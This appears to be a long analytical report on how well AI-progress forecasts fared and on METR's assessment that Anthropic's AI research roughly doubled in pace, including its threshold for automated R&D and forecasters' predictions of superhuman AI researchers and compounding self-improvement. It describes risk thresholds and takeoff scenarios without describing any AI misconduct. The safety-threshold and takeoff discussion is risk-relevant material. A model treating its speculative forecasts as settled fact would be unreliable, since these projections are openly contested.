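| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
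| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecasts were close on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too high on SWE-bench and too low on Cybench and OSWorld. Some of this precision is accidental. The RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis. The starting values for several benchmarks also changed when OpenAI announced its o3 model, so early respondents may have used older values.

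Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations respondents gave. Some had not extended the existing trend in scores on Cybench, a hacking test, and many thought companies would be reluctant to report high scores on it. The latter group confused what models can do with what companies will publish, and forecasters of any dangerous ability could make the same mistake.

Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings. Their median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The medians' average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time, though three questions are too few to judge the respondents' accuracy.

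On weapons, many respondents doubted that a model could help an expert develop a truly novel threat, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But OpenAI would also raise the rating if a model gave enough help to someone with basic training. Respondents didn't expect that either, but Epoch AI judges that GPT-5.2 seems to have met this condition.

### Grading AI 2027

The AI Futures Project grades its *AI 2027* scenario by pace. A value of 1 means that events are on schedule, and 0.5 means that they are happening half as fast as forecast. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* put progress on the measurable predictions at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

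The grade depends a good deal on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule, so the authors averaged by category to stop it from dominating. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, and taking their median gives 84%. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) described the result as progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI) at two-thirds of the expected pace. The grade is a less direct measure of AGI progress than that description suggests, since it includes items such as OpenAI's valuation.

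Some of the predictions fared very differently from the average:

- **SWE-bench Verified.** The scenario had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%.
- **Revenue.** OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, against a forecast of $18 billion.
- **Valuation.** OpenAI was worth $500 billion in October 2025, a level the scenario had placed in June.
- **Time horizon.** Growth in the 80% horizon was at 66% of the pace of the published curve, but at 104% of the pace of the curve the authors' model should have produced.

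The published curve contained an error, but it was the forecast readers saw, so 66% is the fairer grade for it. The 104% figure is more useful for judging the model behind the curve.

AI 2027's estimate of how much AI speeds up software research also received a low grade, mainly because its starting point was too high. AI 2027 was published before METR's trial found that AI had slowed experienced developers down. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project explained that its estimate for late 2025 was about what it had originally assumed for early 2025. AI's help with research had improved, but from a lower level than assumed.

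*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside check, found a smaller delay. It concluded that the predictions for August 2025 came true in September. Progress forecast to take four months therefore took five, which is 80% of the expected pace and not far from the authors' grade. The check's author used OSWorld-Verified instead of the original OSWorld named in the scenario and considered the two interchangeable.

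In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the grade to between 70% and 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Not all of the rise reflects faster progress, because they also removed the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included the SWE-bench miss, and the computing predictions for late 2025. Dropping expired predictions is sensible for measuring the current pace, but they still belong in the forecasters' record. The largest remaining error was about how much attention the public would give AI, although the authors wonder whether they chose a poor survey to measure it.

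The takeoff in AI 2027 begins about 21 months after the scenario's publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would begin after 32 months, in late 2027. At 90%, it would begin after 23 months, in March 2027. AI 2027's forecasters also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so in February they moved the start to mid-2028.

By August, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Eli Lifland's was January 2030. They define an automated coder as AI so useful for coding that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than do without it. All three forecasts assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible. This makes them harder to score, because if a company pauses training, the forecaster has a reason to discount a missed date.

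### Dates for general AI

On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, people predict when someone will announce the first general AI system. On 26 July 2026, the site's list of questions gave the median of about 1,900 forecasters as October 2032. On 4 September, a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog gave the site's median for AGI as February 2033. If the reader meant the same question, the median had moved four months later in six weeks. Kokotajlo's median for the automation of coding, by contrast, moved earlier between February and August, from 2029 to November 2027.

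The median expert on FRI's panel gave a much later date still, 2050, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert put the chance of that at 80%, and allowing for the other 20% moves the point of even odds to about 2057. Part of the gap between 2033 and 2050 comes from FRI's demanding definition of AGI, which requires a commercially available system to beat a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

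Accuracy on short-run questions doesn't yet show whose long-run forecasts to trust. In the 2022 tournament, FRI found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their views of long-term risks. In the survey for 2025, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 made higher benchmark forecasts than other respondents, but Epoch AI found no significant difference in accuracy between the two groups.

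### How the forecasts went wrong

SWE-bench Verified shows the risk of extrapolating from a short burst of growth. When o3 was announced, the best score had jumped from 55% to 71.7% in one step, and some respondents argued that benchmarks saturate quickly once scores start to climb. *2025 in AI predictions* records a more extreme forecast that a model would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam by the end of 2025, when the best score turned out to be 37.2%.

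The panel's median time-horizon forecasts matched the long-run trend and were too slow, so using a longer window of data is not always safer. Todd explains that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the two trends. This compromise was reasonable given what he knew, but it led him to forecast far too low on FrontierMath. He expected 32% by the end of 2026, but the best model had 40% a year early and 94% by September.

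Forecasts on the revenue question were too low partly because the survey gave an outdated baseline, but mostly because forecasters underestimated growth. The survey's baseline of $4.7 billion included a figure for OpenAI from August 2024, and by December the total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the survey's baseline. Applying the same multiple to the December total gives about $22 billion, still well short of the actual $30.4 billion.

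The time-horizon question also had an outdated starting point. When the survey opened, METR's chart did not yet include Mythos Preview, the model that nearly reached the experts' year-end median. Anthropic had announced it 13 days earlier, on 7 April.

There is less evidence that people's intervals are too narrow. Todd reports that three of his formal forecasts fell within his intervals and two predicted much slower progress than occurred. Even with well-calibrated 80% intervals, a forecaster would get three or fewer out of five inside them about a quarter of the time. The tournament is more suggestive, because superforecasters gave an average probability of only 9.7% to the four AI outcomes that happened. But anyone can avoid misses by making their intervals wide enough. Lifland's 10–90% range for the automated coder runs from June 2027 to October 2070, which is compatible with almost any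 plan.

The same four outcomes show why related benchmarks should not count as separate evidence. Dividing the specialists' probability by the superforecasters' gives a likelihood ratio between 2.2 and 3.7 for each outcome. If the outcomes were independent, multiplying the ratios would favour the specialists' forecasts by a factor of about 65. But general progress in language models drove much of the result on all four. If they count as a single piece of evidence, they favour the specialists by a factor of only about two to four.

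A forecast of a benchmark score can miss because the benchmark is flawed. Epoch AI doubted that faulty questions had held SWE-bench scores near 80%, because earlier analyses had found errors in only 5 to 10% of them. OpenAI then audited 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, had tests that reject correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. A model that had never seen the expected answers might therefore struggle to score much above 84%, so the median forecast of 88% may have been out of reach for reasons unrelated to ability.

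The forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the published result was 40.7%, but Epoch later found many errors in the version used. It is therefore unclear how accurately the forecast predicted mathematical ability. OpenAI's ratings can also change for reasons other than ability. A survey question about persuasion had to be voided when OpenAI removed that category from its framework.

A high score on RE-Bench does not show that AI could replace machine-learning researchers. The best model scored 1.13, where 1 matches the human experts' baseline, but Epoch AI points out that the benchmark's tasks have clear feedback and few parallel strands of work, unlike research on a codebase with millions of lines. Real-world effects can also be larger than expected. Revenue was nearly double what the same respondents forecast, though they also expected public concern about technology to rise more than fourfold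 and it rose by less than half. Even if they had known a benchmark score in advance, they could not have used it to predict which effects would follow.

### What helps

In the 2022 tournament, simple rules such as assuming no change or extending the current trend did better than individual forecasters. FRI notes that these rules suited many of the questions, which were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. In the survey for 2025, by contrast, assuming no change would have been less accurate than the median forecast on all five AI benchmarks. On Cybench, its error would have been 47 points, compared with 20 for the median forecast. A base rate for AI should therefore include the rate of growth, though the forecaster still has to choose the period over which to measure it.

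There is better evidence for combining forecasts. The median of the tournament's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's. There was weak evidence that the combined forecasts beat a forecast of no change, but no evidence that they beat extrapolating the trend. These results cover all the tournament's subjects together. Averaging also only removes errors that differ from person to person. If everyone on a panel starts from a time horizon of 1.5 hours when a model with a 3-hour horizon already exists, their median forecast will contain the same error.

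Practice with scored questions has the longest record outside AI. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most superforecasters qualified by their results in a geopolitical tournament, and research published in 2015 found that they stayed accurate over several years. Their skill did not carry over to the tournament's AI questions, where specialists gave higher probabilities to all four outcomes.

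Superforecasters have since revised their views more than experts have. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, their average rating of AI's likely impact by 2040 rose by 0.39 on a ten-level scale, compared with 0.20 for experts. They now expect a model to reach an 80% horizon of eight hours in 2028, while experts expect this in 2030. This suggests that superforecasters respond to evidence about AI, but more questions need to resolve before we can tell whether they have become more accurate. Todd says his forecasts improved after he corrected his assumptions about the trend, which is encouraging, but he was assessing himself.

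Forecasters can also agree in advance on what a test result would mean. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot with FRI in which eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters predicted how much AI progress would speed up under several hypothetical conditions. A forecaster who has answered such a question can't easily reinterpret the result afterwards. The pilot was too small to show that this makes forecasts more accurate, but it addresses how benchmark results translate into consequences, which gave the earlier surveys the most trouble.

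## METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic: an estimate of doubled speed

For most of 2026, outsiders had to judge how fast Anthropic was improving its models from the scores it published and its own account of what produced them. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR's staff examined the company's internal data, and on 5 November they published their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the increase was probably due to AI.

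Published numbers support the first conclusion fairly well. The second depends much more on evidence that Anthropic removed from the report.

### What Anthropic shared and what it withheld

Anthropic gave METR figures on pretraining (the first stage of training, when a model learns from a huge body of text), reinforcement learning, and the computing power used for training. It also shared benchmark results for internal models, analyses of how much AI was speeding up the company's work, and forecasts for future models. METR interviewed the staff responsible for these areas.

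In return, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether a finding depended heavily on the missing material. METR says it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. METR concedes that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

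Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its Responsible Scaling Policy, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he explained the redactions by saying that the causes of the speed-up are commercially sensitive and that publishing them could show other developers how to go faster, which would make the risks worse.

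The second reason is serious, because if Anthropic has found a better way to use AI in research, a full explanation would spread it. But this secrecy also keeps outsiders from challenging the explanation, and Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public later that month. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that donations fund METR and that it takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access to their models and tokens to run them.

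Anthropic agreed to narrower redactions for a separate project. In October it gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the access its own risk assessors have, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't access model architecture, customer data or legally privileged information. Anthropic can't veto the findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it hides. That gives the company a reason not to redact too much, but the basic conflict remains because the facts that explain why a model improved quickly are often the ones competitors most want to know.

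### Two years of progress in one

METR's main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capability index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A year of progress at the new rate equals about 23 months at the old one, with an interval of 18 to 34 months.

The ratio is close to 1.86, the lowest of Anthropic's April estimates for Claude Mythos Preview. The higher estimates, which depended on a single model, have not lasted.

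Mythos fits the new line well. At 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic would gain 0.9 months on its old trend every month and be about five months ahead by early April, which matches the lead Anthropic had calculated for Mythos. But Claude Opus 4.6 was still near the old line in February, when the new line would have put it about three months ahead. A bend in October 2025 describes the year as a whole and doesn't show that progress sped up in that month.

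METR's broader judgement is that the pace has roughly doubled, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace. That range is rightly wider than the confidence interval, which accounts for scatter in the scores but not for the possibility that the index is a poor measure of what Anthropic's models can do. Most of the METR staff on the project came to share this judgement, but disagreements remained.

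METR also considered a marked acceleration surprising. Further gains usually get harder to find as research advances, and much of AI progress depends on larger training runs, so some other input would have had to grow a great deal. A finding that goes against the investigators' expectations is less likely to be wishful thinking, but that doesn't show that the index is right.

### Models outsiders had not seen

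From the released models alone, a reader could still argue that Anthropic's models made a single jump in April, with Mythos, and then went back to improving at their normal pace. Zvi calls this a valid argument about the public data, although he had always doubted it.

METR's data included three newer models that Anthropic had not released. According to The Indian Express, they were codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and finished training in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. These models make it possible to tell a one-time jump from a lasting change of pace.

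The difference can be estimated from the numbers Anthropic published in April. The old trend rose 13.6 points a year, and Mythos was 5.8 points above it. If progress had then returned to the old rate, the index would have gained 13.6 + 5.8 = 19.4 points in the year to October 2026, or 1.4 times the usual amount. A line fitted through several evenly spaced models would give about 1.5. A ratio of 1.9 requires a gain of nearly 26 points, so the later models must have been further above the old trend than Mythos was.

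METR's interval starts at 1.5, however, so the data do not quite exclude the single jump. They make it an unlikely explanation.

The unreleased models also explain why METR's ratio of 1.9 is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had given in its system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's explanation that it added data from new models. After a year, a ratio of 1.7 puts the trend line 9.5 points above the old one, and a ratio of 1.9 puts it 12.2 points above. That gap of under 3 points is smaller than the margin of error Epoch AI gives for a single leading model on its public index, so the two ratios agree about as well as anyone could expect.

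The ratio depends on the models' dates as well as their scores. Anthropic's earlier charts dated each model by its announcement, which comes after training and testing. If a chart dates unreleased models by the end of their training instead, they appear earlier than they would have under the old method, and the line becomes steeper. If the newest models appear two months earlier for this reason, a gain of 26 points that seems to have taken 12 months would have taken 14 by the old method, and the ratio would fall from 1.9 to about 1.6. The ratio is comparable with the earlier pace only if all the models are dated from the same stage of development.

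Forecasters outside Anthropic who followed only public releases in October were looking at models up to several months older than the company's best unreleased model. A safety test designed to be hard for the best public model might already have been too easy for Model 4.

### One company's pace and the field's

A company can double its rate of progress without much change in the field's overall pace. The best score on Epoch AI's public index rose at a steady rate from September 2024 to September 2026, with no visible change around October 2025.

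Catching up explains some of this. If the leading company's score rises from 150 to 164 in a year while its rival's rises from 143 to 165, the rival gains 22 points, but the best score on the market rises by only 15. A trend fitted to both companies' models will show a smaller acceleration than one fitted to the rival's alone, because the leader had already reached levels that are new only for the rival. Some analysts gave the same explanation for Mythos in April.

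Anthropic doesn't seem to have been far enough behind in October 2025, though, for catching up to explain a doubling. Mythos scored about 161 in early April, 5.8 points above Anthropic's old trend, which puts that trend at about 148 six months earlier. Epoch's trend for the whole field was at about 152 at that time, so Anthropic was 3 or 4 points behind. If METR is right, Anthropic gained 12 extra points over the following year. The two indices are only roughly comparable, but the gap would have to be three times as large for catching up to be the whole explanation.

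The rest probably comes from comparing different models and benchmarks. Epoch's index has no scores for unreleased models from Anthropic or its competitors, who may also have better models than they have released, so it could show an acceleration late. Scores on the AECI's internal benchmarks may also have risen faster than those on the public ones. METR examined only Anthropic, so its report can't establish whether other companies also sped up.

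### Looking for the cause

METR is confident that the speed-up did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training, and this is its firmest finding about the cause.

Computing power could still have contributed to the index's rise. Suppose a company quadruples its training compute every year, and each increase adds about the same number of points. That would help explain why the index rises, but not why it began rising faster. Compute would have had to grow faster than before to explain the acceleration, and METR, which had the company's figures, found that compute did not account for it.

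The finding weakens a popular explanation for Mythos, that Anthropic had simply trained an unusually large model. If training compute didn't grow faster over the year as a whole, model size can't account for a year of faster progress, though a large model can still stand out from the models around it.

Anthropic's progress could also have sped up because it hired more researchers, gave them more computing power for experiments, or had a run of good ideas. METR names non-AI factors as one reason its estimate of the acceleration may be too high, and thinks they probably played a large part in late 2025.

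According to Infobae, METR thought that by October 2026 about 80% of the acceleration was due to Anthropic's use of AI. METR stresses how uncertain the number is, and Chan and Huamani describe the attribution to AI as the researchers' guess. Ruling out training compute makes AI a more plausible cause, because the company's use of AI is one of the inputs that clearly grew. But METR may have overlooked other causes, and readers can't check how it weighed the ones it considered. The 80% is better treated as informed opinion than as a measurement.

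If AI's share of the acceleration was small in late 2025 and large a year later, a single straight line since October 2025 hides a change. Suppose other causes added a constant 0.3 to the old pace of 1, and AI's share of the acceleration grew from 30% to 80%. AI would have added 0.13 at the start and 1.2 at the end. The total pace would have risen from 1.4 to 2.5 times the old one, with an average of nearly 2. For the pace to have held steady at 1.9, the other causes would have had to fade about as fast as AI's contribution grew, which is possible but would be something of a coincidence.

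The invented numbers only illustrate why the difference matters. A year of data with a handful of record-setting models is too little to distinguish a steady pace of 1.9 from one that averaged 1.9 and was still rising. METR did see signs that some growth rates had recently increased again.

### Twelve times as productive

Anthropic's employees gave a much higher estimate of AI's help. In informal polls on the company's Slack, people who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. The Indian Express notes that this was double the gain staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

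METR considered the polls very weak evidence. Respondents put little effort into their answers, and faster individuals don't make the whole company faster by the same factor. The people with access to the best internal model may also be the ones whose work it suits. Developers in METR's 2025 trial had also misjudged how much AI helped them.

Ryan Greenblatt has a formula for the effect of faster labour on AI progress. With his preferred exponent, the twelvefold gain in the polls would make progress 2.9 times as fast if it were real and applied to everyone's labour. METR's central numbers imply that progress was about 1.7 times as fast because of AI, which corresponds to a 3.5-fold gain in labour under the formula. So either the polls overstate the gain by a factor of more than three, or labour matters less than it does in the formula.

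The doubling between polls is a reason to think that the newer model helped more, but it supports little beyond that. Even if people overstated their productivity, a doubling of their answers would mean a doubling of their productivity if both groups exaggerated by the same factor. But the newer model had its own group of users, who may have exaggerated more or less than the earlier group did.

In interviews, staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and that fully autonomous contributions matter less so far, although METR saw signs that they will soon matter more. Together, the interviews and surveys seemed to METR to point towards AI doubling the pace of progress, but it found them hard to interpret. The staff know the work best, but they are also the people whose polls METR discounted.

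### Errors in both directions

The AECI consists largely of tasks that a program or a language model can grade, so, like Epoch's index, it may have sped up more than general ability did. Suppose the pace doubled on tasks that are easy to check but rose by only a fifth on everything else. If the two kinds count equally, the overall pace is 1.6 times the old pace. For this reason, METR restricts its conclusion to well-specified tasks and says it is less certain how far the acceleration extends to broader, less clearly defined work.

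Anthropic's growth may also have been unusually slow during the comparison period, 2023 to 2025, and METR knows of possible reasons for this. If the company's normal pace was 20% faster than METR measured, the ratio falls from 1.9 to 1.6. Part of the apparent acceleration would then be a return to the normal pace, and less of it would be due to AI. The same doubt applies to the speed-ups in METR's time horizons and Epoch's index. One internal model in METR's data, Unreleased 2022, extends the record further back, which can help show whether the later years were typical.

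Other errors would make the estimate too low. The AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's effects in the real world. Anthropic may also automate more of its research, which would speed up progress further and make a ratio based on the past year out of date.

METR considered whether algorithmic progress, training compute, compute for experiments, or data could stop this from happening, and found no significant limits for the next 12 months. This is the least secure part of the assessment. METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail, and it says it isn't confident in its final view. Zvi reports that Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis, so outside experts can't check it for things METR may have missed.

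Finding no bottleneck also doesn't show that progress will keep accelerating, since a company whose pace has doubled could stay at that pace. For the pace to keep rising, each improvement in the models must speed up research enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding the next one. METR sees a substantial risk of continued acceleration, partly because it observed no sharply diminishing returns, but the measured ratio is evidence only about the past year.

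### Has Anthropic crossed its threshold?

Anthropic's policy sets its threshold for automated research at a sustained doubling, attributable to AI, of the overall pace of progress. The company's public estimates stayed below that level through the summer and autumn. Its August Risk Report put AI's effect on its research below a factor of 2. The September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5, according to Zvi, and the card for Haiku 5.5 estimated about 1.7.

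These numbers are better read as successive estimates of one trend than as a rapid climb from 1.5 to METR's 1.9 in six weeks. "At least 1.5" is only a lower limit, and the step from 1.7 to 1.9 came from adding models.

The private version of the August report was less definite than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just under 2, and that Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low but still found it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". That is hard to dispute, because an estimate just under 2 can't show that the true factor is below 2 when its error is many times larger than the gap.

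METR also reviewed the August report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR also said that the public report understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

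Progress can be about twice as fast without AI having doubled it, because other factors may have caused part of the increase. If AI caused 80% of the increase, there are two reasonable ways to calculate its effect. One adds AI's share of the increase to the old pace. The other divides the present pace by the pace Anthropic would have had without the additional help from AI.

| Total pace, compared with the old one | Old pace plus AI's share | Present pace divided by pace without the extra AI help |
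|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 2.1 |

At METR's central estimates, AI's effect is below 2 on both calculations. It reaches 2 if the total pace is 2.25 times the old one on the first calculation, or 2.7 times on the second. METR would not be surprised by either value.

Whether Anthropic has reached the threshold could depend on the baseline. The August statement compares research with AI to research without it, but Anthropic's researchers were already using AI between March 2024 and October 2025, so the pace in that period included some help from it. If AI had already made progress 20% faster in that period, its total effect in October 2026 would be 1.2 × 1.67, or about 2. Anthropic would then have reached the threshold compared with a world without AI, but not compared with the earlier period.

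AI's speedup may also not count as "sustained." The faster trend has lasted a year, but METR thinks other causes mattered a good deal at the start and AI's contribution has grown since, so AI's own effect may have been close to a doubling for only a few months. Anthropic controls the definition that determines whether that is long enough.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded from the assessment and Anthropic's policy that the company seems to have crossed the threshold already. She described this as her own reading, and it goes further than METR's official finding that a crossing by July was plausible. AI's contribution appears to have grown since July, so her view is easier to defend for November than for the summer. But "plausible" still fits the published evidence better, because METR's central numbers are too close to the threshold, and the 80% figure too uncertain, for a confident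 answer either way.

Anthropic doesn't need to resolve this before it acts. METR calls the level an early-warning threshold, and an early warning has to come before everyone agrees that the pace has doubled. Crossing the threshold commits the company mainly to pursuing the goals on its safety roadmap, so wrongly treating it as crossed would do far less harm than wrongly waiting.

McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, though it was "hard to say exactly how much". He didn't take a position on the threshold. He said Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where it stood against its policy and what it was doing to strengthen safety and security. Anthropic could use that analysis to resolve much of the disagreement without revealing research secrets, by stating which pace it uses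 as the baseline, how it separates AI's contribution from other factors, and how many months count as sustained.

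## What forecasters concluded from METR's report

On 10 November, five days after METR's report and before Anthropic's own analysis, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher during 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development a good deal. By their definition, a company would rather rely on such AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had previously given even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and Eli Lifland's median had been about 2030.

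Zvi puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Ramez Naam argued that AI agents inside the leading companies could reliably do only minutes of work unaided. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself, saw a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or somebody would overthrow the government.

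To get from METR's report to a superhuman researcher in 2027, a forecaster has to accept most of four assumptions:

- AI caused most of Anthropic's acceleration.
- The faster pace will last, and probably keep rising.
- Gains on well-specified tests carry over to messy research.
- METR correctly interpreted the evidence that Anthropic redacted.

### From a doubled pace to a date

METR's central estimates are that the pace of progress doubled and that AI caused about 80% of the increase. Without AI, the pace would have risen to only about 1.2 times its earlier level, so AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast (2/1.2) as it would otherwise have been. Lifland and colleagues use the same figure and calculate that AI's effect on progress was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, which implies that the scenario would have reached this level in about March 2027.

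In August, the group judged that progress was running at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace, but that figure was an average across predictions about many subjects. The new comparison covers only AI's effect on AI progress, and in February the scenario had still looked much too fast on that subject.

One report could move the group's dates so far because its forecasting model is sensitive to how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) introduced a version that put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* did. Much of the difference came from assuming a smaller speedup in that period. METR's estimate directly challenges that assumption.

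The model also needs a level of ability at which AI can automate coding. The group first set this level using METR's time horizons, but nobody knew which horizon would be long enough, or whether any would. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains that by August the group preferred coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The group subtracts 1 from the uplift so that no help counts as zero, estimates how quickly the remainder doubles, and extends the trend until coding is fully automated.

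The forecast depends heavily on the starting value. In the spring, Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them four times as productive, while Ryan Greenblatt guessed 1.55 times. Subtracting 1 to get the productivity gain leaves 3 and 0.55, which are almost two and a half doublings apart. If the gain doubled every six months, switching between these starting values would move the forecast by about 15 months.

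Before METR's report, the group had already moved its dates earlier. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by August it was November 2027. The November revision therefore continued a series of changes in one direction, and the AI Security Institute's revisions also all went one way. Either the evidence kept surprising the group, or each revision was too small.

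### How much of the acceleration came from AI

The simplest objection is that Anthropic progressed faster because it spent more. *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by Dean Ball of OpenAI, reports that some sceptics at OpenAI and Google DeepMind criticised the redactions or pointed out that Anthropic's spending on computing power was growing even faster than its models' capabilities. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seemed to explain much of the acceleration. Their analysis does not establish how much AI contributed.

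METR was confident that growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, but companies also buy computing power to run experiments and AI agents. Progress made by running agents is hard to attribute to spending or AI alone. If Anthropic spends another billion dollars on agents that carry out its experiments, an economist can correctly attribute the resulting progress to spending, and METR can correctly attribute it to AI. The distinction matters for forecasts because progress that depends on ever more spending will slow when spending stops growing.

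METR also thought other causes could have started the acceleration. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, argues that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough couldn't account for how long the acceleration had lasted. This is a good argument against a single breakthrough, whose benefits should eventually run out. The argument is weaker against hiring, since a company that doubles its research staff can work faster for as long as it keeps them.

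Zvi reports in *AI #195* that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra matches Claude Fable on Epoch's capability index. If AI had doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic alone, its models should have been pulling ahead of OpenAI's. OpenAI may have sped up too, Anthropic's lead may be in unreleased models, or the acceleration may be smaller than Anthropic's own index suggests.

Comparing 1.7 with 2 overstates how much attribution matters for Anthropic's safety threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, says that under the policy in force since July, overall progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the acceleration must be plausibly attributable to AI rather than to growth in computing power or other inputs. On this wording, AI doesn't have to account for the whole doubling. That makes her view that Anthropic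 has crossed the threshold easier to defend, and the company disclosed before its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the definition. Her view is weaker on the baseline, because the policy requires a comparison with the fastest earlier rate, and METR knew of reasons why Anthropic's earlier progress might have been unusually slow.

### A doubled pace or a rising one

If Anthropic's pace stays at twice the old rate, the next twelve months will bring two years of earlier progress. If the pace itself doubles over those months, rising exponentially from 2 to 4, they will bring

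∫₀¹ 2 × 2^t dt = 2 / ln 2 ≈ 2.9 years

where t is the time in years. At the 13.6 points a year that Anthropic's index used to rise, the steady pace would add 27 points and the rising one 39.

The past year's data are barely enough to tell a constant pace of progress from one that doubled. A constant pace of 1.9 and a pace that doubles from 1.3 to 2.6 both give 1.9 years of progress between October 2025 and October 2026. During that year, the two curves are never more than about 2 points apart, which is less than Epoch's margin of error for a single leading model on its public index, about 3 points in either direction.

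The table shows how far above the old trend Anthropic's best model would have been under each pattern, if both patterns had started from that trend on 1 October 2025.

| | Constant pace of 1.9 | Pace rising from 1.3 to 2.6 | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | 4 points | 2 points | Near the old line |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | 6 points | 4 points | 5.8 points |
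| October 2026 | 12 points | 12 points | Not published |

Opus 4.6's score fits a rising pace better, while Mythos's fits a constant pace better. Together, the scores give a likelihood ratio close to 1, so someone who thought a constant pace three times as likely before seeing them should still think so. Forecasts for 2027 therefore depend mainly on what people already believed about AI improving itself.

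Cotra's most alarming conclusion depends on whether the acceleration compounds. If it does, she writes, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Naam had argued in September, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, that the feedback from better AI to faster research would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself.

A simple model shows what such a weak loop would mean. Suppose each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to produce a further improvement r times as large. The total gain is then

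1 + r + r² + … = 1 / (1 − r), for r below 1

The loop sustains itself when r reaches 1. If the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak for that, r is between 0.1 and 0.2, and feedback adds only 11 to 25% to the original gain.

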